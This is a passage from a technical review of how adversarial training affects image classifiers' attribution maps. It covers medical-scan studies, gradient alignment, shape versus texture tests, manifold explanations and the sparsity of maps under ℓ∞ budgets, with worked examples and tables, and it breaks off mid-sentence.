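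AdvProp keeps the network with the main normalisation set, and the CIFAR-10 experiments show that such a network can have almost no robustness. Each prediction has to use either the main set or the auxiliary set, so quoting the clean accuracy of the first beside the robust accuracy of the second would describe a classifier that does not exist.

Users of the network do not normally know whether an incoming image is adversarial. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore also averaged the two classification tokens with adjustable weights. Changing the weights trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, and each setting still requires only one pass through the network.

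A shared normalisation set can look robust under a weak attack, as the fully shared CIFAR-10 network did under ten steps of PGD. On ImageNet at 16/255, Xie and Yuille's shared network had 20.9% accuracy after 2,000 steps of PGD, compared with 39.2% for a network trained on adversarial images alone. The network with separate sets had 38.3% when it used the auxiliary set. With only five attack steps in training instead of 30, the shared network's accuracy fell to zero, while the network with separate sets still had 31.2%.

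### Chest X-rays and other medical scans

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) applied separate normalisation to medical images and asked radiologists to rate the resulting attribution maps. They compared standard training, adversarial training with one normalisation set, and adversarial training with two. All three networks were 50-layer ResNets, and the ℓ∞ budget was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 1.3/255).

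The largest dataset was CheXpert, with 191,027 chest X-rays for training and 202 for testing. The researchers also used 3,081 slices from 917 knee MRI scans and 6,691 image patches from 888 lung CT scans. They measured diagnostic performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

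Adversarial training with one set significantly lowered the AUC on the MRI and CT images, and lowered it less on the X-rays. With two sets, Han and colleagues found no significant difference from standard training. Han and colleagues' 2020 preprint gives the AUC for each diagnosis:

| Scan and diagnosis | Standard training | Adversarial training, two sets |
|---|---|---|
| CT, tumour malignancy | 0.952 | 0.955 |
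| MRI, healthy knee ligament | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| MRI, partly injured ligament | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| MRI, ruptured ligament | 0.921 | 0.918 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| X-ray, fluid in the lung tissue | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| X-ray, consolidation | 0.918 | 0.936 |
| X-ray, pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| X-ray, collapsed lung tissue | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| X-ray, air around the lung | 0.865 | 0.791 |
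| X-ray, fluid around the lung | 0.912 | 0.931 |

The CT and MRI results are nearly identical, but the X-ray results do not establish equal performance. The X-ray differences are as large as 0.07, with some scores higher and others lower. With only 202 test images and a significance threshold of p < 0.001, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Han and colleagues suggest that performance on pneumonia was worse because only 2.4% of the CheXpert images show it.

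They also tested the networks on 22,433 X-rays from another institution. The network with two sets again did better than the network with one and came close to standard training, though it was slightly worse for three conditions, including an enlarged heart. When the researchers varied the amount of training data, the network with two sets improved on most diagnoses as data increased. For three conditions, the network with one set did no better with all the X-rays than with a tenth of them.

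Han and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to excessive smoothing. Adversarial training makes the loss change less as the image changes, which may remove sensitivity to fine details that distinguish diseases. In their plots, the loss surface was much less smooth with the main set than with the auxiliary set, even though the filters were the same. This agrees with the evidence that one network can behave in two ways, but it doesn't show that smoothing caused the drop in accuracy.

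*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* found no benefit from separate normalisation sets when classifying kidney cancer from tissue images. The AUC on clean images was 0.960 with standard training, 0.954 with ordinary adversarial training and 0.946 with two sets. The difference between standard training and two sets was not significant, and two sets protected no better against PGD than ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training lowered the clean AUC by only 0.006, so a second set had little loss to recover.

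### The radiologists' ratings

For the attribution maps, Han and colleagues used the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. Six radiologists rated the maps for 100 images of each scan type. A score of 0 meant no relation between the highlighted areas and the disease, 3 meant a definite partial relation, and 5 a clear and unambiguous one. The mean scores were:

| Scan | Standard training | Adversarial, one set | Adversarial, two sets |
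|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Most of the improvement came from adversarial training itself for X-rays and CT, and from the second set for MRI. The best average rating was still below 3, and individual ratings varied widely. One radiologist rated the MRI maps higher on average after standard training (1.65) than after adversarial training with one set (1.05).

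To test whether any kind of noise in the training images would improve the maps, the researchers also trained networks with random pixel noise. One radiologist rated 100 chest X-ray maps from each network, with averages of 1.14 for weak noise, 1.35 for strong noise and 2.14 for adversarial training. This suggests that choosing the perturbation adversarially matters, though only one person rated the maps.

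According to the preprint, all six raters co-authored the study. The differences between standard and adversarial maps are large, but independent raters would make the comparison more convincing. The ratings also measure whether a map points to the disease, which it could do without being faithful to the network. The article's main text does not state whether the maps for the network with two sets came from the main or the auxiliary set. If they came from the auxiliary set, they explain the robust predictions and not the clean predictions, whose accuracy matched standard training. Han and colleagues leave open whether such maps would make diagnoses more accurate or reliable.

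## Input gradients that resemble the image

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks follow the outlines of objects, and the radiologists in Han and colleagues' later study gave these networks' gradient maps higher ratings. Both findings rely on visual judgement. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, instead measured how closely a gradient matches its image and related this to the size of the change to the image needed to alter the prediction.

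### Alignment and the distance to the boundary

Etmann and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at an image x as the Euclidean length of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. This is the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface on which the prediction switches, and it does not depend on the correct label. They define the alignment between the image and its input gradient g as

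$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|}$$

where ⟨x, g⟩ multiplies each pixel value by its gradient entry and adds up the products. Alignment equals the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and g. It is largest when the map is a scaled copy of the image and zero when the two are perpendicular. Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant has no effect on it.

A linear classifier without a bias predicts the sign of the score ⟨x, w⟩, whose gradient with respect to x is w everywhere. The shortest path from x to the decision boundary is parallel to w. Moving a distance t along this path lowers the absolute score by t‖w‖, so the score reaches zero at t = |⟨x, w⟩|/‖w‖. This distance equals the alignment between x and the gradient.

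Two linear classifiers with weights (1, 2) and (2, −1) both give a positive score to the two-pixel image x = (3, 4). The first score is 11. Dividing it by the length of the weights, √5 or about 2.24, gives an alignment of 4.92, which is also the distance from the image to the closest point on the decision boundary, (0.8, −0.4). The second score is only 2, so the alignment is 0.89, and the closest boundary point, (2.2, 4.4), is also 0.89 away. Each classifier's input gradient equals its weights, so the first gradient map has its larger entry at the brighter pixel, while the second has a negative entry there.

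The distance to the boundary no longer equals the alignment when the classifier has a bias. Adding −10 to the first classifier's score lowers it from 11 to 1 and brings the boundary to within 0.45 of the input, but doesn't change the gradient or the alignment. With a bias b, the distance is only guaranteed to be at most α(x) + |b|/‖w‖.

### The bound for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. While the same units stay active, each logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant from the biases. The distance to the decision boundary is hard to compute, so Etmann and colleagues approximate it by assuming that the current linear piece extends to the boundary. Their linearised distance is the gap between the logits of the predicted class and a rival class, divided by the length of the gradient of that gap. The rival is the class for which this ratio is smallest.

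Call the gradient of this gap g† and the constant part of the gap β†. The gap is then ⟨x, g†⟩ + β†. Dividing by ‖g†‖ and using the triangle inequality gives a bound like the one for the linear classifier. But an ordinary attribution map shows g, the gradient of the predicted class's logit alone, and replacing g† with g adds another term:

$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x) \;+\; \|x\|\cdot\left\|\frac{g^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|}-\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right\| \;+\; \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

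Here ρ̃ is the linearised distance. If the last two terms are small, an image far from the boundary must have a well-aligned map. The last term comes from the biases, including the running means in batch normalisation, and is zero in a network without biases. The middle term is large when the gradient of the predicted class's score points in a different direction from the gradient of the difference between that score and its rival's. If an image has length 100 and the two gradients are 30 degrees apart, the middle term is about 52. This may be far more than the distance, in which case the bound permits any alignment, including zero.

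### Experiments with a gradient penalty

Etmann and colleagues did not use adversarial training in their experiments. They trained with an additional penalty on the length of the loss gradient:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|^2\right]$$

When the gradient is shorter, a small change to the image raises the loss less, so a larger λ tends to make the network more robust. The researchers trained 16 small networks on MNIST, with λ from 10 to 180,000, and fine-tuned a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet with seven values of λ from 10⁴ to 10⁷. For each network, they attacked 1,000 test images in three ways to estimate the distance to the decision boundary.

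On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance for every attack used to measure it. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off. These networks never trained on adversarial examples, so the result concerns robustness in general. Drawing on other studies, the 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* also describes clearer gradients as an apparently general property of robust models.

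The relation is much weaker for individual images. On MNIST, the images furthest from the boundary also had the best-aligned maps, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation between the two within any one network. The linearised distance agreed closely with the distance found by attack on both datasets, so it does not explain the lack of correlation. In the ImageNet network that Etmann and colleagues examined, the median of ⟨x, g⟩/‖g‖ was about zero, so roughly half the maps correlated negatively with their image. Alignment is defined as the absolute value of this quantity, so its rise with robustness on ImageNet reflects a wider spread of values in both directions.

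The terms of the bound partly explain the difference between the datasets. In the version of the bound that uses g†, alignment made up less than 55% of the right-hand side for the least robust ImageNet network and almost 85% for the most robust one. The penalty seems to have made these networks behave more like the linear classifier. On MNIST, the linear part accounted for nearly all of the gap between the logits until the median distance reached about 2.4, when its share suddenly fell below half. Alignment levelled off at about the same point.

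### Shape and texture tests

A gradient that resembles the object suggests that the network relies on the object's shape. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) tested for this reliance by altering test images to destroy either texture or shape and recording how many predictions stayed the same.

They altered images in three ways. Stylising repaints a photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces the textures but keeps the overall layout. Saturation pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1 until the picture is almost two-valued, which removes most of the texture but keeps the outlines. Patch-shuffling cuts the image into a grid of patches and shuffles them, which destroys shape.

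Adversarially trained networks are less accurate to begin with, and a weaker classifier might respond differently to altered images for that reason alone. Zhang and Zhu therefore added a control, an underfitted network trained on clean images to about the same clean accuracy. They also counted only images that the network in question had classified correctly before the alteration. The results for 18-layer ResNets on Caltech-256, a set of about 30,600 photographs of objects, were:

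| Test images | Standard training | Underfitted control | Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (all images) | 83.32% | 69.04% | 66.41% |
| Stylised | 16.83% | 9.75% | 19.75% |
| Saturated, highest level | 20.03% | 23.08% | 51.91% |
| Shuffled, 2 × 2 patches | 84.76% | 75.59% | 58.13% |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 patches | 51.50% | 33.41% | 20.14% |
| Shuffled, 8 × 8 patches | 10.84% | 6.03% | 7.70% |

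The saturation results are the clearest evidence that adversarial training reduces reliance on texture. On stylised images, its advantage over standard training is only three points here, though it was larger on TinyImageNet (18.81% against 7.25%). The results on shuffled images are harder to interpret. With 4 × 4 patches, the adversarially trained network scored 31 points below the standard one, but the underfitted control was also 18 points below the standard network. More than half of the 31-point drop could therefore reflect weaker classification rather than a preference for shape.

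Zhang and Zhu also filtered the images by spatial frequency. When only gradual changes in brightness remained, a network trained with PGD kept 71.1% of its correct predictions and the standard network kept 15.8%. When only fine detail remained, the PGD-trained network kept 3.6% and the standard network 16.5%. Zhang and Zhu say this supports their conclusion, since textures consist mostly of fine detail. But sharp outlines also contain fine detail, so the results fit a preference for coarse structure at least as well as a preference for shape. Zhang and Zhu acknowledge that no alteration completely separates shape from texture.

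They also compared attribution maps, using SmoothGrad with 100 noisy copies of each image. The maps of adversarially trained networks were sparser than those of normally trained networks and followed the contours in the image more closely, even when the image was stylised or saturated.

### Gradients that stay close to real images

Almost every possible combination of pixel values looks like static. Photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and researchers often picture that part as a curved surface, called the image manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A change to a photograph produces another plausible photograph if it stays on this surface, and otherwise adds something that photographs do not contain. If adversarial training turned the gradient towards the surface, the gradient would look more like part of an image.

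Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, estimated how far adversarial examples lie from the image manifold on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained a generative model that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and used the distance between the image and its rebuilt version as the estimate. They then attacked several networks with the same large ℓ2 budget. On all three datasets, adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lay closer to the manifold than those for standard networks, and training with stronger attacks brought them closer still.

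Kim and colleagues conjecture that input gradients come to resemble the image because adversarial training straightens a tilted decision boundary. Suppose inputs have two features, the first near +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second close to 0 for both. Linear classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) then classify the data equally well. From the input (1, 0), the first classifier's boundary is a distance of 1 away, and an attack has to move the input towards the other class. The second classifier's boundary is only 0.1 away, and the shortest attack moves the input almost entirely along the second feature, which hardly varies in real inputs. Training on adversarial examples would penalise the second boundary heavily. When Kim and colleagues trained small networks on two elongated clouds of points, standard training produced a tilted boundary, and adversarial training removed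 the tilt.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made this idea precise. They split the gradient into a part g_on, which points along the manifold, and a part g_off, perpendicular to it. If f is a class score, u is small random noise and u_off is the part of the noise perpendicular to the manifold, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(x+u_{off})-f(x)\big)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2\right]} \;\approx\; \frac{\|g_{off}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

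For small noise u, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ⟨g, u⟩, and the average square of this change is proportional to ‖g‖². If the noise is perpendicular to the manifold, the average square is proportional to the squared norm of the perpendicular part of g. A network that barely responds to off-manifold noise therefore has a gradient close to the manifold, and vice versa. In the two-feature example, the ratio is 0 for the weights (1, 0) and 100/101 for (1, 10).

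The theorem expresses one property in two ways, so it cannot explain why training would produce that property. Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation, which they acknowledge is not a rigorous proof. A penalty on the gradient's length is the sum of a penalty on g_on and a penalty on g_off. Reducing the classification loss requires some sensitivity along the manifold, because that is where the images of different classes differ, but none in the perpendicular directions. Training can therefore remove g_off without reducing accuracy.

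Their experiments fit the argument. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 using a gradient penalty, random noise or adversarial training, each at many strengths, and estimated the manifold near each image as a flat 128-dimensional space. Networks trained with none of these methods, or with low strengths, were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to noise along the manifold. As the strength increased, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell, while sensitivity to noise along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Past a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold also began to fall, and clean accuracy fell steeply with it.

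Srinivas and colleagues measured how image-like the gradients were by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model that estimates how to change an image to make it more probable. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate strength, then declined. Etmann and colleagues instead found a steady rise on ImageNet, but they used a different measure, and their networks may not have reached that strength.

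This account is also relevant to the loss of clean accuracy. Removing the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe should lower clean accuracy, because those features help to classify clean images, whereas off-manifold sensitivity is useless on clean images and could be removed without any loss. The CIFAR-10 curves suggest that robust training first removes mostly off-manifold sensitivity, and that accuracy falls when training begins to suppress differences between real images.

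Other measurements show an effect in the same direction. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports that, in one comparison, the fraction of the gradient along the manifold was 0.68 after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget and 0.31 after standard training. It also reports that during standard training the gradients align with the manifold early on, then lose this alignment as the network fits the labels more closely. Fitting the training labels too well may therefore be partly why standard gradients are noisy.

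Kim and colleagues found a trade-off between clean accuracy and gradient quality. They measured quality by removing pixels in order of their attribution scores and retraining a classifier on what was left. Across CIFAR-10 networks trained with different perturbation budgets, quality rose with the budget and clean accuracy fell. The one exception was the plain gradient after ℓ2 training, when the test removed the lowest-scoring pixels. Multiplying the gradient by the image gave better scores than the gradient alone. The networks were small, with 73.6% clean accuracy after standard training. The budget also drove both quantities, so a method that recovered clean accuracy differently, such as by using more data, might not lose gradient quality.

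### Boundary geometry and randomised smoothing

A different explanation looks at the decision boundary and makes no reference to a manifold. For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary and so points directly at what separates the classes. In a ReLU network, the gradient at x describes only the linear piece that contains x. If the nearest stretch of boundary lies in another piece, the gradient may be perpendicular to a surface that is not part of any real boundary nearby. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue that robust networks have smoother boundaries, so their gradients describe the nearby boundary more accurately. ("Normal" in the title means perpendicular.)

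If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around x, and x′ is the nearest boundary point, then the gradients at x and x′ differ by at most λ‖x − x′‖. Robust training lowers λ but also pushes the boundary further away, so the bound gets tighter only if λ shrinks by a larger factor than the distance grows.

Wang and colleagues measured the difference on 50-layer ResNets, using the closest adversarial example they could find as x′. On ImageNet it was 8.48 for the standard network, 1.61 after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 0.41 with an ℓ2 budget of 3. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 59.9 to 1.23 with adversarial training. These figures depend on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions, since some exceed 2 and two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. Robust training shrinks gradients, which would lower the figures even if the angles stayed the same.

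If boundary geometry is what matters, using it directly should improve a standard network's maps. Wang and colleagues ran integrated gradients from the nearest boundary point instead of a black image, and measured the share of attribution that fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. For the standard network, the share rose from 0.50 to 0.54. Adversarial training raised it to 0.65 with the ordinary black baseline. By this measure, the new baseline produces only a small part of the improvement that adversarial training does. Wang and colleagues caution that the boxes are imperfect and that their analysis doesn't cover methods such as Grad-CAM. They also say the geometry complements the theory of non-robust features, and both could be true.

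Any complete explanation has to cover networks that never trained on adversarial examples. One such case is randomised smoothing, which adds many samples of random noise to the image and averages the network's outputs:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+u)\right]$$

The averaging lets one prove that the prediction stays constant within a certain Euclidean distance of x. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, applied it to a 50-layer ResNet trained on noisy ImageNet photographs. They then changed images step by step to raise the score of a chosen class, within a very large ℓ2 budget of 40. The altered images took on recognisable features of that class, as Tsipras and colleagues had found with adversarially trained networks. The procedure tended to produce one coherent object when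 the noise was higher, and fragments scattered across the picture when it was lower.

Kaur and colleagues judged their images by eye, and an image built over many steps differs from a single attribution map. Smoothing also directly affects gradients, since the gradient of the averaged network is the SmoothGrad map of the original network. Some of the clarity may therefore come from cancelling noise in the map. But *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a gradient-alignment term from the loss used in noise training, which suggests that the training also contributes.

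### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, 2022) tested whether the relationship also runs in reverse, with image-like gradients producing robustness. They added a term to the training objective that directly promotes such gradients, and report significant robustness to attack on several datasets and architectures. Models with more image-like gradients were more robust, and promoting these gradients also improved existing adversarial training methods.

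It is hard to show in such experiments that alignment itself causes the robustness. Etmann and colleagues had suggested a possible training term, λ(‖x‖²‖g‖² − ⟨x, g⟩²). It is zero when the gradient g is a multiple of the image x, so minimizing it encourages alignment. But a network can also lower it by shortening the gradient, and a gradient penalty increases robustness whether or not the maps improve. A convincing test would have to compare networks whose gradients are equally long but differ in alignment.

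Alignment does not guarantee robustness in general. The linear classifier with weights (1, 2) and a bias of −10 has an alignment of 4.92 at the image (3, 4), but a change of length 0.45 can flip its prediction. Ganz and colleagues did, however, find evidence that networks trained for aligned gradients tend to be robust.

### Resemblance and faithfulness

None of these measures of resemblance tests whether a map marks what the network uses. Adebayo and colleagues used an edge detector to warn against judging maps by appearance, and Kim and colleagues raise the same objection for gradients. The objection applies less to the input gradient, because it is computed from the weights and changes when they change. But the gradient is an exact derivative for standard networks as well as adversarially trained ones. A standard network's noisy map correctly shows that small changes to scattered pixels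 affect its output, as adversarial examples confirm. Adversarial training changes the network, so a clearer map afterwards is not a more faithful description of the original network.

High alignment can even be a sign that a map is less faithful. The open gap at the top of a handwritten 4 helps distinguish it from a 9, so a faithful map may put weight on those black pixels. When black is coded as 0, that weight adds nothing to ⟨x, g⟩ but increases ‖g‖, which lowers the alignment. Etmann and colleagues warn about this case. Srinivas and colleagues add that in some datasets the whole image carries information about the class, so even a perfect classifier's gradient need not highlight an object.

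Alignment also depends on how the pixels are coded. Subtracting 3.5 from both pixels turns the image (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5). If the biases of the two earlier classifiers change to compensate, every prediction, gradient and distance to the boundary stays the same. But alignment drops from 4.92 to 0.22 for the classifier with weights (1, 2) and only from 0.89 to 0.67 for the one with weights (2, −1), so the less robust classifier now has the better-aligned map.

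## Sparse attribution maps after ℓ∞ training

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget tends to concentrate attribution maps on fewer pixels. Zhang and Zhu saw this in their SmoothGrad maps, and in an extreme case, the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, one feature ends up with all the weight. Image-like gradients also appear after ℓ2 training, gradient penalties and randomised smoothing, but sparsity seems to depend on the norm that limits the perturbation.

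### How the budget becomes a penalty

A linear classifier with weights w and bias b gives an input x the score ⟨w, x⟩ + b. With labels of +1 and −1, the classifier is right when its margin, y(⟨w, x⟩ + b), is positive. A perturbation δ changes the margin by the sum of the terms y w_i δ_i. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can set each δ_i anywhere between −ε and ε without using up any of the budget for the others. The worst choice is therefore δ_i = −ε y sgn(w_i), which lowers the margin by ε|w_i| for every feature:

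$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\big(\langle w, x+\delta\rangle + b\big) \;=\; y\big(\langle w, x\rangle + b\big) - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

Since the loss falls as the margin rises, adversarial training of a linear classifier is standard training with every margin reduced by ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It therefore favours classifiers with a small ℓ1 norm.

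An ℓ2 budget limits the perturbation's total length, which the attacker must divide among the features. The most damaging perturbation is δ = −ε y w/‖w‖₂, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. For any norm budget, the worst-case reduction is ε times the dual norm of w, the largest value of ⟨w, δ⟩ over all δ with norm at most 1. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

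The weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have Euclidean length 1, so an ℓ2 attacker can reduce the margin of either linear classifier by the same amount. Their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.4, so an ℓ∞ attacker can reduce the margin by 40% more for the second classifier, whose weight is spread over both features.

The two penalties also treat weak features differently. Suppose that ε = 0.1, that the existing weights have Euclidean length 1, and that each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.03 to the average margin. Giving the feature a weight of 0.01 then adds 0.0003 to the margin. It also raises the ℓ1 norm by 0.01, which increases the ℓ1 penalty by 0.001, so the classifier does better without the feature. The same weight raises the Euclidean length by only about 0.00005, which increases the ℓ2 penalty by 0.000005, so under that penalty the classifier does better with the small weight. This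 is why ℓ1 penalties produce weights of exactly zero and ℓ2 penalties generally do not.

Ordinary ℓ1 regularisation, a common way to obtain sparse models, adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the average loss and pushes the weights toward zero with the same strength throughout training. In adversarial training, the penalty is inside the loss for each example. Once an example has a large margin even under attack, its loss is nearly flat, so it contributes little to the weight updates.

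### Two measures of sparsity

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly a map distributes its total. One takes the absolute values of the d attributions and sorts them from smallest to largest, v₍₁₎ to v₍d₎. Then

$$G(v) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\left(\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}\right)$$

If all the values are equal, each share v₍ₖ₎/‖v‖₁ is 1/d. The brackets add up to d/2, so the sum is ½ and the index is 0. If only one value is non-zero, it comes last in the order and has a share of 1. Its bracket is 0.5/d, so the index is 1 − 1/d, or 0.75 for four features and 0.9987 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

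Hoyer sparsity compares the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the map:

$$H(v) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

Hoyer sparsity is 0 when all absolute values are equal and exactly 1 when only one is non-zero. Its scores are not interchangeable with Gini scores: the map (0, 0, 1, 3) has a Gini index of 0.63 and a Hoyer sparsity of 0.74. As a reference point, pure noise drawn independently from a normal distribution around zero has a Gini index of about 0.41 and, for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21.

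Multiplying a whole map by a constant changes neither measure. Some researchers instead count the values below a fixed threshold, but that count also rises when every value shrinks by the same factor. Robust training makes gradients smaller, so the count alone cannot show that a map has become more concentrated.

### One-layer networks

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied how the penalty acts during training. Their main theorem covers classifiers with one layer of weights and a convex loss, such as logistic regression. They shift each feature so that its averages for the two classes are equal in size and opposite in sign. The strength of the feature is then a_i = 𝔼[y x_i], which is positive if the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.

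In the simplest case, a feature is independent of the others within each class. If its weight is not zero, one step of training with a learning rate of 1 changes the size of that weight, on average, by at most

$$\bar g\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,a_i - \varepsilon\big)$$

where ḡ is the average slope of the loss on the attacked inputs and is never negative. With ε = 0.1, a weight of the correct sign on a feature of strength 0.03 shrinks by at least 0.07ḡ. With the wrong sign it shrinks by at least 0.13ḡ. A feature of strength 0.3 has a bound of +0.2ḡ, so its weight can grow. In standard training ε is 0, and the bound for the weak feature becomes +0.03ḡ, so nothing in the theorem stops its weight from growing too.

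A weight of exactly zero moves by ḡa_i in the helpful direction, even if its feature is weak, and later steps push it back. This should produce small weights that hover around zero instead of exact zeros. The full theorem covers groups of features that may depend on one another, and bounds a weighted average of their changes.

The theorem describes a single average training step, because Chalasani and colleagues found the weights at the end of training too difficult to analyse. The effect is strongest early in training, since ḡ shrinks as the classifier fits the data. Their version for more than two classes needs stronger assumptions, including that all features are independent.

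For a one-layer network, sparse weights lead directly to sparse integrated gradients. If the output is F(x) = A(⟨w, x⟩) for some smooth function A, the attributions relative to a baseline x′ are

$$IG_i(x) = \big[F(x)-F(x')\big]\,\frac{(x_i-x'_i)\,w_i}{\langle x-x',\,w\rangle}$$

Each feature's share of the output change equals its share of the score change. For example, with weights (2, 0, 1), a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 5, 2), the score rises by 4, half from the first feature and half from the third. A logistic output rises from 0.5 to 0.982, so the attributions are 0.241, 0 and 0.241. The second feature gets no attribution despite having the largest value. The same paper proves that for one-layer networks, adversarial training also amounts to a penalty on unstable integrated gradients.

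Chalasani and colleagues tested sparsity on two tables of data and three image collections. Mushroom describes about 8,100 mushrooms by 22 categories such as shape and colour, and the task is to tell which are edible. Spambase has 57 numerical features for each of 4,601 emails. They used logistic regression for both, convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a wide residual network for CIFAR-10. For comparison, they also trained each model on clean data with an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on its weights. The gains in average Gini index and the losses of clean accuracy, both relative to standard training, were:

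| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Attribution method | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| | DeepSHAP | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.007 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Integrated gradients | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| | DeepSHAP | 0.08 | 4.7% | 0.003 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
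| Mushroom, 0.1 | Integrated gradients | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase, 0.1 | Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

DeepSHAP is a variant of DeepLIFT based on Shapley values. The table reports gains in sparsity because some maps, such as those of the mostly black MNIST images, are sparse to begin with.

On Mushroom and Spambase, the ℓ1 penalty made maps about as sparse as adversarial training did, which is consistent with the linear calculation. On Spambase, it also reduced accuracy less. Several Mushroom features had a large average attribution after standard training and almost none after adversarial training. On the image datasets, the ℓ1 penalty was much less effective. The accuracy losses are not perfectly matched, but on CIFAR-10 adversarial training increased sparsity more and reduced accuracy less. The 4.7-point loss on Fashion-MNIST is hard to reconcile with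 the paper's summary, which calls the drop in performance small.

### From weights to gradients

In a deep network, many paths lead from each pixel to the output, and the input gradient sums the products of weights along all of them. The gradient can have no zeros even when many weights in each layer are zero, so an ℓ1 penalty on the weights does not directly control how sparse the attribution map is.

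Adversarial training acts on the gradient instead. Over a small enough distance, the loss is nearly a linear function of the pixels, with the gradient in the role of the weights. The calculation for the linear classifier then gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta,x,y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_1$$

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, use this approximation to explain sparse maps. For a loss whose gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, they show that the linear approximation is off by at most λ/2 times the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation. This bound is 64 times larger when every value of a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255 than when every value changes by 1/255, so the argument is much stronger at small budgets. The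 penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, while many maps show the gradient of the correct class's probability. With cross-entropy, the two differ only by a factor that is the same for every pixel, so they are equally sparse.

However, a small ℓ1 norm does not guarantee a sparse map. The network could halve the norm by halving every entry of the map, which would leave the Gini index and Hoyer sparsity unchanged. In the linear classifier, weak features got zero weight because using them would have raised the adversarial loss. Extending that argument to networks requires showing which function the training selects.

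### The limit for two-layer ReLU networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove such a result for networks with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_j, x\rangle + b_j)$$

and two classes labelled 0 and 1. The theorem does not concern the usual adversarial training loss. It concerns a related objective that adds three terms:

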